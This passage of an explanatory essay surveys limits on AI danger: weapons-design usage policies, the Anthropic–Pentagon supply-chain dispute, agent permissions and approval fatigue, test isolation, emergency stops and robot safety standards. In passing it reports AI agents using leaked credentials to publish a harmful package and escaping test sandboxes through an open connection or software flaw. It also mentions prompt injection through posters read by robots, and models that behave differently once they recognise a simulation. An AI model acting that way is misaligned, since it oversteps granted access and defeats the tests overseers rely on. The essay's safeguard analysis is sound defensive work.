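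Lee is watching how many humanoid robots there are, what they cost and how easily people can repair them. If specialised machines improve quickly while humanoids stay rare, he will take it as a sign that people are still essential. He would conclude that he was wrong if the number of cheap, reliable humanoids rose rapidly, even if they had bad hands, because people could redesign the machines the robots use to have bigger knobs.

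## What can limit these dangers?

In Karnofsky's main scenario, AIs can defeat people only because people have already put them in charge of machines and weapons. People can therefore reduce the danger by limiting what they let AIs do. Companies restrict what their models help to design and what their agents may do, engineers restrict how robots move, and governments have begun to say which decisions they will not leave to AI.

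### Company rules on weapons design

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* prohibits using Claude to design, modify or test weapons, to write software that aims or fires them, or to fit them to drones. The ban also covers biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons. The current version took effect on 12 November 2026, according to the policy tracker ConductAtlas. Anthropic monitors use, blocks some answers as the model produces them, and can suspend or close an account.

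Such a rule works best when the purpose of a request is clear. Advice on making a germ deadlier is suspicious whoever asks for it, but a surrogate model of airflow is as useful for an airliner as for a missile. An engineer can also ask how hot a cone gets without saying what it will carry. Anthropic does not ban whole industries, so it has to judge the purpose of aerospace work case by case, and the policy includes no figures on how often Anthropic gets this right. The ban also covers only Anthropic's own products, so it does not apply to open models, which anyone can download and run without a company monitoring their use.

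Anthropic can give governments different terms. According to its help page *Exceptions to our Usage Policy* (March 2026), the company considers factors such as an agency's legal powers, the safeguards against mistakes, and how much independent and democratic oversight the agency has. It may allow foreign intelligence analysis, for example, but its ban on weapons design still applies.

The public policy is a poor guide to what a government may do with the same model, because the military's terms were looser. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), those terms already permitted offensive cyber operations in January 2026. Anthropic later agreed to drop most of the remaining restrictions but refused to drop two, neither of which was a general ban on weapons design.

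Governments can also isolate the model, as the US laboratories did for Aires Tide by running it on computers with no outside connection. An agent on such a computer can't email a machine shop or hire anyone. But isolation also keeps the model's maker from seeing how it is used. On Claude Gov, Anthropic's version for national security customers, a safeguard scores each prompt for risk, but Anthropic can't read the scores and the safeguard can't block anything. Only the customer can notice misuse, so the safeguard does little when the customer is the one misusing the model.

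The last check on a design is the person who approves it. People made the final choice for Aires Tide, and an engineer at GKN inspected the agent's script before relying on its loads. How much this check helps depends on how well the reviewer can verify the design. A reviewer who read only the agent's summary of the overstressed compressor blade might have approved it, but comparing the stress with the strength of the metal would have revealed the problem in a minute.

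### Anthropic and the Pentagon

US defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it signed an agreement with the company worth up to $200 million. That autumn the two sides began to discuss putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon wanted a contract that allowed "all lawful uses", but Anthropic refused to allow two uses, lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

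Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the department that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing, where a mistake could be grave. The company also argued that AI makes possible forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. It offered to help the department move to another supplier.

The government's main argument is that the military should decide how it uses the products it buys. Defense contractors don't normally make that choice, and Hegseth told Anthropic that other suppliers would never hold a veto over the department. Thayer (2026), writing for a think tank that supports the government's position, argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that a company may decline the work, but that a supplier that reserves control over lawful military uses leaves commanders uncertain whether they can rely on it. This argument has some merit,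 since a commander needs to know before an operation whether the software will do the job.

On 24 February 2026 Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. He said that if it refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk, a label that can shut a company out of defence work, or might use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused. President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's technology, and the department applied the label under two laws. Anthropic challenged both uses of the label, and the courts reached different conclusions.

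| | District court, California, 27 August 2026 | Appeals court, Washington, 25 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Result | Anthropic won on most claims | The government won, 2–1 |
| Can Anthropic interfere with the model? | It has no access once the model is deployed | It trains the model and could in theory supply altered updates |
| Why did the government act? | To punish public criticism | Because contract talks had failed |
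| Did Anthropic get a fair hearing? | No | Yes, given the urgency of war |

The California judge, Rita Lin, relied on the government's conduct. Days before calling Anthropic a threat, Hegseth had proposed treating it as essential to national security, and right afterwards his department was still pursuing a contract. Those facts are hard to reconcile with a real fear of sabotage. The appeals court was interpreting a different law, which in its view does not require the government to show malice. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, warns that the reasoning could be applied to other contractors, such as a logistics firm that won't send staff into a war zone without protection.

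Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 18 November, the administration urged the court to refuse (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

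The department has not softened its position on Anthropic. *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line* (Stan, 2026) reports that in October Michael ruled out the company's return. *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (Freedom Bunker, 2026) quotes a November interview in which he complained that Anthropic's terms forbid weapons development and battlefield management. Both bans are in the standard policy, but the court record suggests that by the end of the talks Anthropic was insisting on much less.

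Neither court decided whether Claude is safe enough to control weapons, and Lin accepted that the department may buy its AI elsewhere. The main weakness of a company's refusal as a safeguard is that the military can use another supplier unless that supplier refuses the same uses. Employees of OpenAI and Google supported Anthropic in court, but only in a personal capacity. The two limits were also only promises in a contract, which Anthropic had no technical way to enforce, and it could not see how the department used the model.

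### Permissions and approvals for agents

An agent can't spend money from an account it can't use. A workshop that wants an agent to buy materials could give it a browser logged in as the manager, or a single function that orders from listed suppliers up to $200 at a time and $500 a day. Without the daily cap, the agent could place any number of $200 orders. As Zhu and Cai explain, a service can check who is calling a specific function, reject wrong inputs and keep a record. Enforcing a rule is much harder when the agent clicks its way around a screen.

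They also point out that a laboratory agent limited to listed procedures, on equipment with its own safety locks, may deserve more trust than a seemingly harmless agent with unrestricted access to networks and passwords. They suggest widening an agent's powers only as far as evidence shows that people can detect and recover from its failures. But developers are giving agents broader powers, judging by the growth in downloads of tools that operate a whole browser or computer. Narrow permissions also fail if an agent uses someone else's credentials, as Claude Mythos 5 did with leaked ones.

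An agent can ask a person to approve actions that a company can't rule out in advance. In an invented example, an agent asks for approval 200 times a day and a careful check takes two minutes. Checking every request carefully takes 6 hours 40 minutes, so the agent saves its supervisor almost no time. The supervisor will probably start glancing at each request for five seconds instead, which takes about 17 minutes a day.

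Supervisors are more likely to approve requests carelessly when harmful ones are rare. If an agent makes 200 requests a day and one in 10,000 is harmful, the supervisor sees a harmful one every 50 days. Hospital staff similarly learn to ignore alarms when most are false. If the agent instead asked only before it spent money, deleted something or wrote to a stranger, and did so ten times a day, careful checks would take 20 minutes. If all the harmful requests were of these kinds, one request in 500 would be harmful, so the supervisor would have more reason to pay attention.

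The company has to decide beforehand which actions are harmful or hard to undo, and it can get this wrong. For example, Mythos 5 had to open an account on a software library before it could publish a harmful package, and opening an account looks trivial. Actions that are easy to reverse can go ahead without approval if the software keeps a record and a way to undo them. A button that lets a person take over helps only if somebody notices in time that they should press it, and Zhu and Cai warn against treating such a button as proof that the person is in control.

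Developers test dangerous abilities in isolated environments, so that a mistake can harm only made-up companies. This failed in the 2026 incidents, mostly because someone had left an internet connection open. Before each run, testers could try to reach an outside address from inside the environment. This would probably have caught those errors, but not the unknown software flaw that OpenAI's models exploited. Isolation also makes tests less realistic, because the environment has to imitate every website and service the agent might use. A model that recognises the imitation may behave differently in real use.

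Anthropic will delay training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. Its CEO, Dario Amodei, also called for mandatory tests by government agencies or testers they license. The delay is voluntary, and rivals don't have to do the same.

### Stopping a machine

A program can check each movement that a model orders before the motors carry it out. The software that Leet and colleagues used to trim their robot arms' movements could also reject a movement. But its rules ignored obstacles, and a short, slow movement can still trap a hand. The researchers also let the model give up on a task that was unsafe or had become impossible, as long as it explained why. This option relies on the model's judgement, but a safeguard has to work even when that judgement is wrong.

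Zhang and colleagues stopped their tests on real robot arms after GPT-6 Astra ordered movements that damaged the equipment. Anthropic now requires safeguards for its customers' more dangerous machines, such as drones near people, industrial presses and devices that deliver drugs. Whenever hardware acts on Claude's output without human approval, a qualified person must be able to watch it and stop it at any time. The machine must also stop, or hold a safe state, if it loses its connection to Anthropic's service. Limits on speed, force or dose must come from the machine or from a controller that the model can't change.

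These rules are sensible, and the last is the most important because it holds even when the model is badly wrong. They are only weeks old, so there is no record yet of whether customers follow them.

Emergency stops suit a factory arm, which has brakes and is bolted to the floor. A walking robot that loses power falls over, perhaps onto someone, so its designers have to decide what a safe state would be on a staircase or while it is carrying hot oil. Stopping a large number of robots is harder. In a 2026 Effective Altruism Forum post calling for research on the safety of physical AI, Alt, Burns-Mill and Nelson note that people might have to visit warehouses, hospitals and homes to shut robots down. If 500 technicians each reached ten robots a day, shutting down a fleet of 100,000 would take 20 days. A permanent network connection would let the maker stop them all at once, but it would also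 give hackers a way in.

### Robots that have to touch things

The international standard for industrial robots, ISO 10218, lets engineers protect people in several ways. They can put the robot behind a fence, make it slow down or stop when someone approaches, or limit its force and pressure so that contact doesn't injure anyone. For a robot that stops, they calculate how far away a person must be when it starts to react:

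d = v(t₁ + t₂) + ut₁ + b

Here v is the person's walking speed, t₁ the time the robot takes to react, t₂ the time it takes to brake, u the robot's speed and b the distance it travels while braking. Engineers usually take v as 1.6 metres a second. For a robot that moves at one metre a second, reacts in 0.1 seconds and brakes evenly for 0.4 seconds, the total distance is 0.8 + 0.1 + 0.2 = 1.1 metres, before any allowance for sensor errors.

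A welding robot can be kept 1.1 metres from the nearest person, but a robot that helps someone out of bed has to touch them. Limiting a robot's force allows contact, but the risk of injury also depends on what the robot is holding. A push of 50 newtons is gentle when spread over a soft pad of 25 square centimetres, but produces thousands of times the pressure through a centimetre of knife edge. Engineers therefore assess the arm, the tool and the task together. This works when a robot does one job for years, but much less well when a general-purpose robot picks up a towel, then a kettle, then a knife.

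Alt and colleagues make a similar comparison with self-driving cars, which have the best-developed safety methods in physical AI. A car is safe largely if it avoids hitting things, but most household and factory tasks require contact. Existing standards also miss harm that involves no collision, such as when a robot hands a knife to a toddler or a laboratory machine mixes a toxic compound. The EU's AI Act treats most advanced physical AI as high-risk and requires monitoring and human oversight, but Alt and colleagues say engineers lack good ways to meet those requirements.

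Robots driven by AI models can also read text in their surroundings. In the real-world trials that Alt and colleagues describe, text on posters and bags worked as prompt injection, even in different light and from different angles. A guard that checks only the size of a movement would not detect that the robot's destination came from a poster.

Safety testing of AI-driven robots is at an early stage. Alt and colleagues cite work in which models recognised a danger when asked about it but did not act safely when they encountered it. On a benchmark called IS-Bench, making models reason about safety before they acted improved safety but substantially reduced their capabilities. That trade-off is also a commercial problem, since customers pay for robots that finish the job. Simulated tests may also overstate the safety of a model that can tell simulation from reality, and researchers can't ethically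 stage many of the dangerous situations with real people.

In the future, a robot that can repair machines might also be able to remove its own limiter or another robot's. Current models can't reliably put a tube in a rack, so there is time to work on this. Alt and colleagues have founded a research group, Convergent Robotics, to attack real robots and find their weaknesses. They have an interest in presenting the field as neglected, and much of their post consists of open questions and what they call intuitions. But the mismatch between the standards and contact tasks follows from how the standards work, whether or not the longer-term fears are justified.

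### What governments have promised

In 2023 the Pentagon reissued a directive requiring autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". This wording allows weapons that pick their own targets after a person launches them. In November 2024 President Joe Biden and the Chinese leader Xi Jinping agreed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

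Trump and Xi discussed a wider commitment in Shenzhen in November 2026. The next day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced that they had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes, as quoted in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. In the same interview, he described the agreement as being that nobody should launch a "major military operation" without a human being involved. This second version is weaker because it would allow a person to order an offensive and leave each strike to software, while the first would require a person to have a part in every strike.

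TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how the agreement would work or how anyone would monitor it. They also still have to decide which operations count as major and how much human involvement is enough. Even if they settle these questions, compliance would be hard to check. Inspectors can count missiles, but a drone that waits for a person's approval looks the same as one that doesn't, and an army could switch between the two by changing its software.

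A person's involvement may be a weak safeguard if the AI decides what that person sees. *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* (Annett and Giordano, 2026), an opinion article from the US National Defense University, argues that AI systems increasingly filter the information and options that reach a commander. Annett and Giordano want military doctrine to spell out where AI may inform a decision, and training that helps officers recognise when its advice is wrong. They also warn that competition makes armed forces less patient with careful evaluation. A commander with 30 seconds to accept a recommended target has little time to check it, much like the supervisor with 200 requests a day.

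US policy includes both efforts to expand military AI and proposals to limit its risks. Hegseth's January memo told officials to put "any lawful use" terms into AI contracts, and in September he announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the military's use of AI and drones. Frudd (2026), in *Bessent*, reports that Senator Mark Kelly introduced two bills in June to preserve human accountability and soldiers' skills as the military adopts AI. Congress has not passed either bill.

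All these commitments concern the use of weapons, and none limits how much of a weapon AI may design, or how quickly, so projects such as Open Arsenal could go ahead unchanged. An AI system could propose a missile, run the simulations and order the parts, and both governments would still be keeping the promise that Bessent described as long as a person took part in the decision to fire it. A promise about design would be harder to verify than one about use, because designs are computer files and a rival would probably see no sign of the weapon until its test flight.
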